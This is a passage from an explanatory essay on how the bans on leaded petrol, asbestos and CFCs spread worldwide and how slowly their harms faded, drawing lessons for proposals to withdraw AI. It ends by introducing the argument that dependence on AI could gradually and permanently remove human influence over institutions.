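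NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) found that total chlorine and bromine from long-lived ozone-depleting gases had continued to decline in the lower atmosphere since the previous assessment in 2018. A NOAA scientist quoted by IT-Online said that their level in the stratosphere over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and by 2025 had fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the ozone hole. At that pace, the rest would take until about 2075, but this is a rough estimate because the decline slows as the amount remaining falls.

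Official recovery dates come from more detailed models and differ by region. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports the 2022 assessment's dates in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If current policies remain in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, by 2045 over the Arctic and by 2040 in the rest of the world. The Antarctic should recover last because its icy clouds make each remaining chlorine atom more destructive.

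These dates may already be too early. In 2025, NASA and NOAA expected the Antarctic ozone hole to recover around the late 2060s, but by their 2026 report the estimate had moved to the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH. Leaks from industrial uses that the treaty exempts could delay recovery further. The most authoritative revision will be NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Its executive summary is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

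Weather can exaggerate the ozone layer's recovery in a single year or hide it, as unusual winds did in 2026. WMO (2026) calculates that the largest ozone shortfall in 2025 was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. Chlorine levels hardly changed between 2025 and 2026.

The harm will continue for some time after the ozone layer fully recovers. Extra ultraviolet light damages the DNA in skin cells, and the resulting cancer often takes decades to appear. A child who grew up under a thinner ozone layer in the 1990s will still have some additional risk of skin cancer in old age.

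### When the harm stopped growing

Exposure to lead and asbestos was already falling before the final bans, as refiners, builders and shipyards used less. Harm stopped growing later, after a delay that depended on the substance. Blood lead levels improved within a few years of the change in petrol, whereas British mesothelioma deaths peaked about half a century after exposure did. This sequence differs from premise 2 of the optimistic argument about AI, in which the chemical harms stop growing after bans and substitutes.

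Some damage also outlasts its cause. Lowering the lead in a child's blood does not seem to undo the harm already done. *The Effect of Chelation Therapy with Succimer on Neuropsychological Development in Children Exposed to Lead* (Rogan, Dietrich and colleagues, 2001) describes a trial with 780 toddlers who had high blood lead. Half received succimer, a drug that binds lead so the body can excrete it, and the others received a placebo. The drug reduced blood lead, but three years later the treated children did no better on tests of intelligence, behaviour or other mental abilities. A larger reduction or earlier treatment might have helped.

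Restrictions and substitutes first stopped exposure to lead, asbestos and CFCs from growing. The harm stopped growing later, and some of the damage was permanent. Later generations did escape much of the harm, which still gives some reason for optimism about AI. But these cases don't support the hope that people could wait until the harms of AI were obvious and then end them quickly. If those harms also take a long time to appear, much of the damage would already have been set in motion by the time anyone acted.

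If AI were withdrawn, people would lose useful systems immediately, while the harm might keep growing for years because of earlier use. A government that watched only the total harm could conclude that the withdrawal had failed, and abandon it. With asbestos, researchers could look for earlier signs in younger workers and in the fibres in people's lungs. For AI, a comparable sign might be whether people who entered an occupation after the withdrawal were learning skills that those hired just before them had lacked.

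## How long the bans took to cover the world

Recovery from these harms cannot begin until exposure ends, which happened decades later in some countries than in others. Japan banned leaded petrol in 1986 and Algeria in 2021. The Montreal Protocol has banned new CFCs for refrigerators, foam and spray cans worldwide since 2010. Asbestos has no worldwide ban, and miners still extract nearly a million tonnes of it a year.

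### Leaded petrol

Tetraethyl lead first went into motor fuel in 1922. Two years later it poisoned a group of workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the evidence on exposure, 80 percent of the affected workers had convulsions and five died. Manufacturers briefly paused production, but by the 1970s almost all the world's petrol contained lead.

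Many countries began to reduce the lead content in that decade, but Our World in Data counts Japan's 1986 ban as the first complete one. According to *Era of leaded petrol over*, a 2021 press release from the UN Environment Programme, most high-income countries had prohibited leaded petrol by the 1980s. That date seems too early, since the United States allowed it in road vehicles until 1996.

China acted while it was still a poor country. Studies in Shanghai between 1988 and 1996 found that lead was poisoning the city's children and that petrol was the main source. The city began to phase out leaded petrol in 1997, and a national ban followed in July 2000. The share of Shanghai's children with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell from 57.8 percent in 1997 to 25.7 percent a year later, and to 5.8 percent by 2006. These figures come from *Important steps to improve translation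 from medical research to health policy*, by researchers who had lobbied for the ban and may overstate their influence. Still, evidence from local children was probably harder for officials to dismiss than studies from abroad.

In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, most of them poor or middle-income. At a UN summit that year, UNEP and others founded the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles, an alliance of governments, charities, and oil and car companies. The partnership gave technical advice, ran publicity campaigns and invested in refinery upgrades, but it had no power to order a ban. It eventually supported 86 countries. Ghana's environment minister recalled that Ghana was one of five West African countries to join its early workshops and declarations. Public testing in Ghana later found high levels of lead in people's blood, which he said made the government more determined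 to act.

Poorer countries were late to give up leaded petrol partly because of their refineries. Adding lead was a cheap way to raise octane, the measure of a fuel's resistance to knock. Refineries could get the same result by processing the fuel further, but many older plants lacked the equipment and their owners couldn't afford it. Countries that imported their petrol could switch more easily by ordering a different grade. Much of sub-Saharan Africa imported its petrol, which helps explain how the region could make the change in only four years.

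Businesses that profited from lead also resisted the bans, and UNEP mentions local oil dealers and lead producers among them. In 2010 Innospec, the main remaining manufacturer of the additive, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to charges that included bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales.

The partnership originally aimed to finish the phase-out by the end of 2008, according to *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, a case study from New Zealand. UN News' *Phase-out of leaded petrol brings huge health and cost benefits* reported that by 2011 only Afghanistan, Algeria, Iraq, Myanmar, North Korea and Yemen still used leaded petrol. Afghanistan, Myanmar and North Korea had stopped by 2016, and Algerian service stations sold the last of it in July 2021. The number of countries using it had fallen from 117 to six in nine years, then took another ten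 to reach zero. War or sanctions had cut several of the six off from outside help. They used little leaded petrol by then, so the final decade mattered less for the world's health than the first nine years.

When Algeria stopped selling leaded petrol, UNEP announced that the end of the fuel would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save 2.45 trillion dollars a year. These figures come from *Global benefits from the phaseout of leaded fuel*, a 2011 study by Tsai and Hatfield of California State University. They estimated what the phase-out had achieved worldwide, so Algeria's switch ten years later can account for only a small part of the total.

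The estimates are also uncertain because nobody can count deaths that did not happen. Researchers have to model how lead affects the heart and then put a price on lives, lost IQ points and crime. Tsai and Hatfield credited the phase-out with averting 58 million crimes, though researchers still dispute how much childhood lead contributes to crime. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana's estimate of deaths from lead was about six times an earlier one, which shows how much the results depend on the model. The phase-out certainly saved many lives, but the true number could be much higher or lower than 1.2 million.

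Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. In July 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2026) published a plan to replace it by the end of 2030, or the end of 2032 in Alaska. The agency is testing three unleaded fuels. AVweb's *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here* explains why the change is slow. Each aircraft will need new labels, revised operating information and a logbook entry, and some will need new engine parts. None of the three developers supports mixing its fuel with a rival's, so pilots may have trouble finding the right one away from home. The FAA has not yet set a detailed schedule for the national switch. It requires airports that accept federal grants to keep selling leaded fuel until safe alternatives are widely available.

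### Asbestos

World consumption of asbestos fell from about 2 million tonnes in 2000 to an estimated 930,000 tonnes in 2025, according to Flanagan's *Asbestos*, a summary for the US Geological Survey. If consumption kept falling at that rate, about 3 percent a year, the world would still be using over 400,000 tonnes in 2050. Russia mined about 310,000 tonnes in 2025, China and Kazakhstan about 250,000 each, and Brazil about 150,000. Known reserves would last some 160 years at the present rate, so a shortage will not end the trade. Much of the demand comes from Asia, where builders use asbestos in cement pipes and roofing sheets.

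More than 50 countries had banned asbestos by 2024, according to the American Society of Safety Professionals article *EPA Bans Ongoing Uses of Asbestos*. But even a clear legal ruling does not always stop production. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court ruled in 2017 that mining, selling and using asbestos were unconstitutional, and upheld that decision in 2023. In 2019, however, the state of Goiás, which has the country's only working asbestos mine, passed a law allowing mining for export. The mine kept operating while opponents challenged the law, and its owner reported export sales of 166,890 tonnes in 2024.

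Goiás passed another law in August 2024 that gives the mine five years to close. The five years begin only when the company and the state agree on a closure plan, which gives the company a reason to delay. They had not agreed on a plan by 30 September 2025.

In the United States, most users abandoned asbestos without a general ban. Consumption peaked in 1973 at 803,000 tonnes, not far below what the whole world uses today. That year the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a case about an insulation worker that opened the modern era of asbestos litigation, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026). Flanagan writes that consumption later fell because concern about health and legal liability led manufacturers to adopt other materials. By 2025 the country used about 50 tonnes, all from stockpiles and all in the chlorine industry.

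The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban two years later. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would deal with a risk, and the judges found that it had not (*Asbestos Ban Under Fire*, 2025). They also held that EPA lacked substantial evidence for the ban (Morgan Lewis, *EPA Announces Ban on Chrysotile Asbestos*, 2024). The ruling left in place a ban on new uses of asbestos and on a few existing products, such as flooring felt and some kinds of paper, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists.

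Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, but EPA did not complete another asbestos ban until March 2024. It covers only chrysotile, or white asbestos, the one type still in commercial use. The rule banned imports of the fibre almost at once but gave existing users longer. Most chlorine plants that use asbestos sheets to separate chlorine from caustic soda must change their equipment by 2029, and the rest by 2036. Asbestos gaskets in equipment for disposing of nuclear material may remain in use until the end of 2037, 48 years after the first attempt at a ban.

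EPA's rule phasing out chrysotile asbestos drew lawsuits from both sides. Chemical industry groups argued that it went too far, while a steelworkers' union, firefighters and public health groups argued that it left people unprotected. In 2025 EPA asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the rule, which could have taken two and a half years, but it withdrew the request in July, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule* (2025). Olin, one of the few companies still using asbestos to make chlorine, dropped its challenge in May 2026 but asked EPA for two more years to comply.

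On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the remaining challenges to EPA's asbestos rule. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote that none of the challengers had standing, because none had properly shown that the rule injured them or their members. The rule stands, but the judges did not decide whether EPA had the authority to make it. Earlier in 2026, another panel of the same court struck down EPA's similar rule on methylene chloride, an industrial solvent. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* reports that those judges thought the agency had exceeded its powers. Other EPA chemical bans could fail for the same reason.

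International law does little to restrict the asbestos trade. The Rotterdam Convention, in force since 2004, lists hazardous chemicals. Exporters must warn buyers about a listed chemical, and the importing government can then decide whether to admit it. Listing is not a ban, as Environics India points out. The list includes the other types of asbestos but not chrysotile, the only type still traded in quantity.

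The treaty's scientific committee has recommended adding chrysotile since 2006, but every member country must agree, so a few can block the listing. Canada, Russia and India were among the objectors in 2006. Insurance Journal (2011) lists Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam as countries that raised problems five years later. A handful of countries blocked the listing again in 2017, according to Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances*. A proposal to let a 75 percent majority decide failed, according to Hazards, a British workplace safety magazine. Chrysotile was due for discussion again in 2025 and is still not on the list.

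The objections seem to reflect economic interests more than scientific doubts. Canada stopped objecting in 2012, after its last asbestos mines closed. Vietnam imports its asbestos, but its factories use it to make roofing sheets.

### CFCs

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time than rich ones. Rich countries had to stop producing CFCs by 1996, apart from a few essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Developing countries with low consumption per person had to freeze their use in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 percent by 2007 and end it by 2010.

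Developing countries also received money. They had released few CFCs and reasonably objected to paying for a problem that others had caused, so in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. A refrigerator factory that changed to another gas could claim the cost of converting its production line, but not the cost of machines it would have bought anyway. Developing and rich countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that approves the spending.

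Some factories broke the ban on CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers had used mainly to make foam. Its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily after 2010, but in 2018 Stephen Montzka, an atmospheric chemist at NOAA, and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year after 2012, which suggested new, unreported production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

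In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from South Korea and Japan, along with models of the wind, to trace roughly half of the rise in CFC-11 emissions, and possibly more, to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. There were too few monitoring stations elsewhere to locate the rest. Chinese authorities stepped up inspections and closed illegal factories, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to about their level before the rise. The Montreal Protocol survived a serious violation, but it relied on countries to report their own production. Scientists took about five years to expose the problem, and they could find the main source only because two stations happened to be downwind.

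A legal exemption could do more lasting damage. The Montreal Protocol sets no limit on how much ozone-depleting feedstock factories may make, because feedstock is turned into other chemicals and very little was expected to escape. In the 1990s the treaty's technical advisers estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5 percent of it, and expected total leaks to decline.

Neither expectation held, according to *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The paper puts typical leakage at 3.6 percent of production: 2.5 percent during manufacture, 0.5 percent during distribution and 0.6 percent during conversion into the final product. Feedstock use also rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Leakage is therefore about 7.2 times the assumed rate, and use is about 2.6 times its 2000 level. Ignoring differences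 between chemicals, about 19 times as much gas now escapes as would have escaped at the assumed rate and the 2000 level of use.

Measurements of carbon tetrachloride, once a major feedstock for CFCs, helped to show that feedstock leakage had been underestimated. After 2010 the treaty allowed almost no uses that release the chemical, but tens of thousands of tonnes still reached the air each year. Old landfills, leaks from making PVC plastic and a 0.5 percent loss of feedstock could not explain that much. Scientists eventually raised their estimate of the chemical's leakage rate to 4.3 percent.

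Efforts to replace other harmful gases caused some of the growth. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but warm the climate. They are now replacing HFCs with newer gases, some made from carbon tetrachloride. Another ozone-depleting feedstock is used to make a plastic for electric-car batteries.

Reimann and colleagues projected that, at present leakage rates, chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes would return to their 1980 level in 2073. If factories met the old 0.5 percent figure, this would happen in 2066, and with no leaks at all in 2065. So seven of the eight years of delay come from careless handling rather than from the exemption itself. If use of every feedstock kept changing at its recent rate until 2050, the delay would be well over ten years. Countries must report how much feedstock they produce, but the treaty only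 urges them to limit the leaks.

### What decided the speed

Measured from the first national ban, the three histories compare as follows:

| Substance | First national ban | Near-global coverage | Years between |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Leaded petrol | Japan, 1986 | 2011, all but six countries; 2021, all | 25; 35 |
| Asbestos | Iceland, 1983, with some exceptions | Not reached | 43 so far |
| CFCs | United States and Sweden, 1978, most spray cans only | 2010 | 32 |

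The starting dates are not fully comparable, because the bans of 1978 covered only one use of CFCs. Counting from the start of an organised international effort is more useful. The Montreal Protocol took 23 years to end legal production of CFCs for most uses, and the petrol partnership took 19 years to end the use of leaded petrol in the last country. The partnership began 16 years after Japan's ban, which did not prompt an international effort on its own. Leaded petrol might have disappeared much earlier if someone had offered poorer countries the same help in 1990.

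Rich countries had a stronger reason to pay for phasing out CFCs abroad than for phasing out lead or asbestos, because CFC-11 from a factory in Shandong also thins the ozone layer over Europe. Lead and asbestos mainly harm people near where they are used, so a country gets most of the benefit of its own ban even if no other country follows. It therefore has less reason to help others, which may be one reason why no comparable fund exists for asbestos. Producers can also obstruct action on asbestos, since four countries mine nearly all of the world's supply and any one of them can block even a warning under a treaty that requires unanimous agreement.

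Withdrawing AI would share features of both cases. As with lead, a country that kept people in charge of its government and economy would benefit even if other countries did not do the same. But its firms might lose business to foreign competitors that still used AI, so it would have a reason to seek an international agreement before acting. Only a few countries are home to the companies that build the most advanced systems. Production would be easier to police if those countries agreed to a ban, but they would also have great power to obstruct one.

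Any agreement on AI would probably also need exemptions, perhaps for medicine or defence. Small exempt uses can last a long time, as leaded aircraft fuel and asbestos gaskets for nuclear material have, and they can also grow, as feedstocks have. The Montreal Protocol's members did not limit feedstock production because they expected leaks to stay negligible. Production has since more than doubled, and they still have no binding limit. Negotiators could avoid that mistake with AI by capping each exempt use or by making its exemption expire unless renewed.

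## The conditions that made the chemical bans work

Five conditions help explain why the bans on leaded petrol and CFCs eventually covered the world. Users had a substitute that did the same job at a tolerable cost. Only a few companies made the substance, and it had a fairly narrow function in the economy. Regulators could measure the substance. Important countries gained by acting, even if others were slow to follow. Asbestos met some of these conditions, which fits the mixed record of efforts to ban it. The optimistic argument about AI covers only bans and substitutes, so it omits most of these conditions.

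### Lead and the catalytic converter

Lead was added to petrol mainly to prevent knock, which occurs when fuel ahead of the spark plug's flame gets hot enough to ignite by itself. The octane scale measures resistance to knock. It assigns 100 to isooctane, a branched hydrocarbon that resists knock well, and 0 to heptane, a straight-chain hydrocarbon that knocks easily. Petrol rated 90 resists knock as well as a mixture of 90 percent isooctane and 10 percent heptane. With higher-octane fuel, carmakers can build engines that compress the mixture of fuel and air harder and get more work from each litre of fuel.

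Refiners could also raise octane by changing the hydrocarbons in petrol. In reforming, they pass low-octane ingredients over a hot catalyst that turns them into ring-shaped molecules such as toluene. Isomerisation turns straight molecules into branched ones, and alkylation joins small molecules into larger branched ones. Blending in ethanol also raises octane. These methods cost more than adding lead, but the difference was affordable. In *As World Celebrates End of Leaded Petrol, Campaign Lessons Can Be Applied*, Cullinan (2021) reports that UNEP's director said the campaign overcame the additive makers' resistance by promoting affordable investments that kept octane at the same level.

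Carmakers came to need unleaded petrol, though drivers had little reason to demand it. To reduce smog, the US Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in exhaust by about 90 percent. Most turned to the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust system holding a honeycomb coated with platinum or similar metals. The metal helps carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal so that the gases cannot reach it, and a few tankfuls of leaded petrol can ruin a converter.

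Lead damaged the catalytic converters that carmakers needed to control a different kind of pollution, so General Motors, which had helped to found the lead additive business, wanted lead out of fuel. From 1974 large American filling stations had to offer unleaded petrol, and most new cars soon had converters. Sales of leaded petrol then fell as people scrapped their old cars. Officials also limited lead to protect health, but one of the country's most powerful industries had a separate reason to support the change. That was partly luck, and other slow harms may not threaten something a powerful industry needs.

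### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, resisted limits on them for over a decade. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how it came to support them. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying ozone. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant danger, but warned that more than 200,000 American jobs depended on CFCs. Without waiting for that research, consumers cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half, and the government then banned most sprays that used CFCs. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market and had more factories than they needed, which kept prices and profits low.

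DuPont's chemists had identified possible substitutes for CFCs by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s, scientists lowered their forecasts of ozone loss and regulation seemed less likely, so the company stopped funding the research. DuPont said in 1986 that it had expected ozone loss to be gradual and scientific answers to come fairly soon, so it thought it had time to wait. British scientists' discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had badly weakened that argument.

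In 1986 two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tested. That September the company announced its support for international limits. It also had a commercial motive. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were freely available. A treaty would create a market for them, and only a handful of large firms had the skill and capital to supply it. Customers could afford the substitutes because coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. If it were 1 percent, for example, a tenfold rise in the coolant price would make the refrigerator 9 percent more expensive.

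In March 1988 an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than two weeks later, DuPont announced that it would stop making the most damaging CFCs, a business with $600 million in annual sales according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had largely chosen its course in 1986, when the substitutes already looked more profitable. Both the science and the expected profits favored ending production, so DuPont's conduct cannot show which mattered more.

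Some substitutes came from outside the chemical industry. DuPont hoped to sell a replacement to the electronics firms that had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards, but the firms switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning.

Makers of lead additives and owners of asbestos mines had no equally profitable replacement to sell, and many of them fought the bans. A ban is easier to police when there are few producers, but having few producers helps a ban pass only if they can profit from the change or others can outvote them.

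### What countries stood to gain

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) argues that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol because it expected to gain far more than it would pay. He reproduces these estimates from EPA, in 1985 dollars:

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
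| Benefits to the United States | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |

On these figures, the benefits to the United States would have been about 65 times the cost if it had acted alone, and about 170 times the cost under the treaty. Acting alone would only have delayed the ozone loss, because other countries' emissions would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100.

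EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) assumed that, without controls, CFC use would grow until 2050. It estimated how much ozone this would destroy and how many more Americans would develop skin cancer, then assigned a monetary value to each death. It projected about 3.7 million extra deaths among people born before 2075. Preventing skin cancer accounted for nearly all the benefits, while protecting fish and crops from ultraviolet light was worth at most about $34 billion.

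Such long forecasts depend heavily on how much weight analysts give to future deaths. Sunstein also gives a rough worldwide estimate up to 2060, based on a Canadian study, of about $1.1 trillion in benefits and $235 billion in costs. Those benefits are less than a third of what EPA expected for the United States alone. The two estimates cover different periods and rest on different assumptions, so neither is reliable in itself. The American case was still hard to overturn, because even if EPA had overstated the treaty's benefits a hundredfold, they would have exceeded its costs.

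The EPA published these figures after the treaty was signed, but White House economists had already reached a similar conclusion. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) presents declassified records of their analysis. The analysis helped settle a dispute within the administration, in which President Reagan overruled opponents in his own Cabinet.

Sunstein contrasts this with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. Influential studies suggested that the United States would pay a great deal under Kyoto and gain little, and it refused to ratify. Britain moved in the opposite direction, first resisting limits on CFCs, which a large British company exported, but later pressing for action on climate. Sunstein claims only that politicians acted on the estimates, not that the estimates were correct. Barrett (1998), in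 *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, calculated that the world should gain overall from Kyoto's cuts if countries made them at low cost. A treaty can therefore be worthwhile overall and still fail to attract a country whose participation it needs.

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, gave more weight to how the Montreal and Kyoto treaties worked. Montreal's limits were permanent and eventually applied to every country. Its members also agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that stayed outside, though they never had to carry out this threat. Kyoto's first limits covered only five years and exempted developing countries. A country that missed its target was supposed to make a larger cut in the next period, but it could hold out for a generous new target.

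*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* concluded that the Montreal Protocol required more than countries would have done separately. Some economists have argued instead that countries would have made the cuts anyway, since many reduced CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required. The study estimated how CFC production rose with income between 1976 and 1988, before the treaty took effect, projected that relationship forward, and compared the result with the treaty's limits. This comparison assumes that countries would have kept behaving as they had before, but news of the ozone hole might have changed their policies even without a treaty.

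Both explanations have some merit. The United States had reason to act alone, but lasting protection needed other countries too. Some of them had less reason to act, partly because skin cancer from ultraviolet light mainly threatens people with light skin. Money from richer countries partly compensated for their weaker incentive.

### Asbestos and its many substitutes

No single material has all the useful properties of asbestos, so different ones replaced it in different uses. Flanagan lists more than a dozen that can do part of its work. Common replacements include:

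- **Pipe and boiler insulation:** glass fibre, ceramic fibre and calcium silicate
- **Cement sheets and pipes:** cellulose or polypropylene fibres to reinforce the cement
- **Brake linings:** aramid (a strong synthetic fibre), steel and glass fibres
- **Gaskets:** aramid, carbon fibre and the plastic PTFE, best known as Teflon
- **Chlorine production:** plastic membranes, or a different kind of cell that uses mercury

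In the United States, asbestos has lasted longest in uses where replacing it is technically difficult. In chlorine plants, the asbestos sheet between the chlorine and the caustic soda has to withstand both while letting salt water through. Switching to membranes requires rebuilding the cells and purifying the salt water more thoroughly. Gaskets for nuclear material must survive radiation that makes many plastics brittle. These uses involve little asbestos and few workers, so regulators could allow more time for replacement at a fairly low risk.

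The much larger Asian demand for asbestos in cement roofing and pipes has a different explanation. Substitutes have worked for decades, but asbestos is cheap, factories already have the machinery for it, and the illness it causes appears much later. A slightly more expensive substitute may not displace the original unless governments ban it or, as in the United States, manufacturers fear lawsuits.

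### Substitutes that caused new harm

Reforming petrol to replace lead could raise its level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, so governments later had to limit benzene too. Some American refiners added MTBE, a high-octane liquid that leaked from storage tanks and made groundwater taste unpleasant.

CFCs led to a longer series of replacements. Manufacturers first turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which mostly break down lower in the atmosphere and so destroy less ozone. DuPont planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with them. But HCFCs still did some damage, and in 1990 Congress scheduled a ban on the most common one. The next replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), don't damage the ozone layer but do trap heat. HFC-134a, which replaced CFC-12 as the usual gas in car air conditioners, warms the climate more than a thousand times as much over a century as the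 same mass of carbon dioxide.

In 2016 the Montreal Protocol's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to reduce HFCs by at least 80 percent over roughly three decades. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), a fact sheet from an institute that campaigns for such cuts, puts the warming avoided by reducing HFCs at up to 0.5°C by 2100, but only about 0.1°C by 2050. The larger figure assumes that demand for HFCs would otherwise have kept growing.

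The switch to HFCs still did more good than harm, because CFCs are even stronger greenhouse gases. Barrett cites a 2007 study that found the Montreal Protocol had already cut greenhouse gas emissions by four times as much as Kyoto aimed to. But people knew about the danger from HFCs long before Kigali. Maxwell and Briscoe reported in 1997 that it worried some car industry executives. The treaty's members could correct the mistake because they still met regularly, had a fund and knew how to phase out a gas.

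Payments to reduce harm can also go wrong. Factories that make the most common HCFC also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Barrett reports that some could earn almost twice as much from Kyoto credits for destroying this waste as from selling the HCFC. This gave them an incentive to make more of the HCFC, which the Montreal Protocol was meant to eliminate.

### Carbon dioxide and PFAS

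Carbon dioxide emissions are easy to estimate accurately from the amount of fuel burned, yet governments have struggled to reduce them. In 1988 a conference in Toronto called for a 20 percent cut in global emissions by 2005. Barrett notes that they had risen by 32 percent by 2004. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to meet the target on their own, but none did.

Most of the other conditions were missing for fossil fuels, which heat homes, move goods and power factories, and which thousands of companies produce or burn. Solar power, wind power and batteries have since become much cheaper, but replacements for jet fuel and for coal in steelmaking still cost more. A country that cuts its emissions gets cleaner air, but it shares the climate benefit with everyone. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that rich countries could afford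 to pay poorer ones not to build CFC industries. With climate change, many of the likely victims are poor and cannot pay the wealthy countries that emit the most.

PFAS, the long-lasting fluorine compounds that some writers compare with AI, are a closer test of these conditions because they too are industrial chemicals. Fairly few companies make the basic compounds, but there are thousands of PFAS, used in firefighting foam, waterproof clothing, medical devices and computer chip manufacturing. Laboratories can detect many individual PFAS at a few parts per trillion, but no standard test measures them all. Governments have restricted some of the best known, such as PFOS and PFOA, but manufacturers have often switched to similar compounds that also persist. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting the whole group, with more time for uses that lack a substitute.

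The conditions can hold for one use of a substance and not for another. Many fire services can now buy fluorine-free foam, while chip makers still lack replacements for PFAS in several manufacturing steps. A ban on one substance can also restrict the replacements for another. Two of the replacements for asbestos could face restrictions because PTFE is a PFAS, as are the plastics in most chlorine-plant membranes.

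### The selection problem

Conditions drawn only from successful bans may be wrong, because failed bans may have met the same conditions. Suppose nine of ten successful bans covered substances with few producers, but so did 27 of 30 failed bans. The proportion would be 90 percent in both groups, so knowing that a substance had few producers would not help predict whether a ban on it would succeed.

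Nobody has a full list of attempted bans that would allow the successes to be compared with the failures. People remember leaded petrol and CFCs partly because governments dealt with them, and campaigners have good reason to retell the successes. Adding carbon dioxide and PFAS to the cases helps a little. Carbon dioxide shows that being able to measure a pollutant is not enough for a ban to work, and asbestos shows that having only a few producers can block action as well as make it easier. But five cases chosen with their outcomes already known cannot establish that any condition is necessary.

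Barrett calls the starting conditions for protecting ozone "unusually favourable", but adds that the task appears easy only in hindsight. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, told the Senate that the ozone treaty imposed substantial short-term costs to guard against dangers that were then speculative.

Regulation also helped create some of these conditions. Around 1980 CFCs had no adequate substitute for many uses, and DuPont had little reason to develop one until limits seemed likely. Someone assessing the conditions then might have concluded that a ban was impractical. The lack of a substitute is therefore stronger evidence against a ban if firms have already tried hard to find one.

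The table below gives a rough judgement of each case. The entries for leaded petrol and CFCs describe the period when most countries were phasing them out, and the other entries describe the present.

| Condition | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Asbestos | PFAS | Carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate substitute | Yes | Yes, once limits were likely | Yes, for most uses | For some uses | For some uses |
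| Few producers | Yes, but they resisted | Yes, and they could profit | Yes, but they resist | Partly | No |
| Narrow function | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Measurable quantity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Gain to a country acting alone | Yes | Yes for the United States, less clear elsewhere | Yes, except for some producers | Partly | Small |
| Result | Gone from road fuel | Production almost ended | Banned in many countries | Some compounds restricted | No general ban |

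## The argument that dependence on AI could remove human influence for good

The governments that banned lead, asbestos and CFCs needed the labour, taxes and military service of the people these substances were harming, a fact the table of conditions leaves out. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this need, and that people would then lose the means to demand a change of course.

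This is a theoretical argument about future systems that could do nearly all human work better or more cheaply than people can. People could permanently lose influence even if these systems did not seek power or conspire against anyone. A shorter version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), appeared at a leading machine-learning conference as a position paper, a category for arguments rather than experimental results.

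### Why institutions serve people

The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
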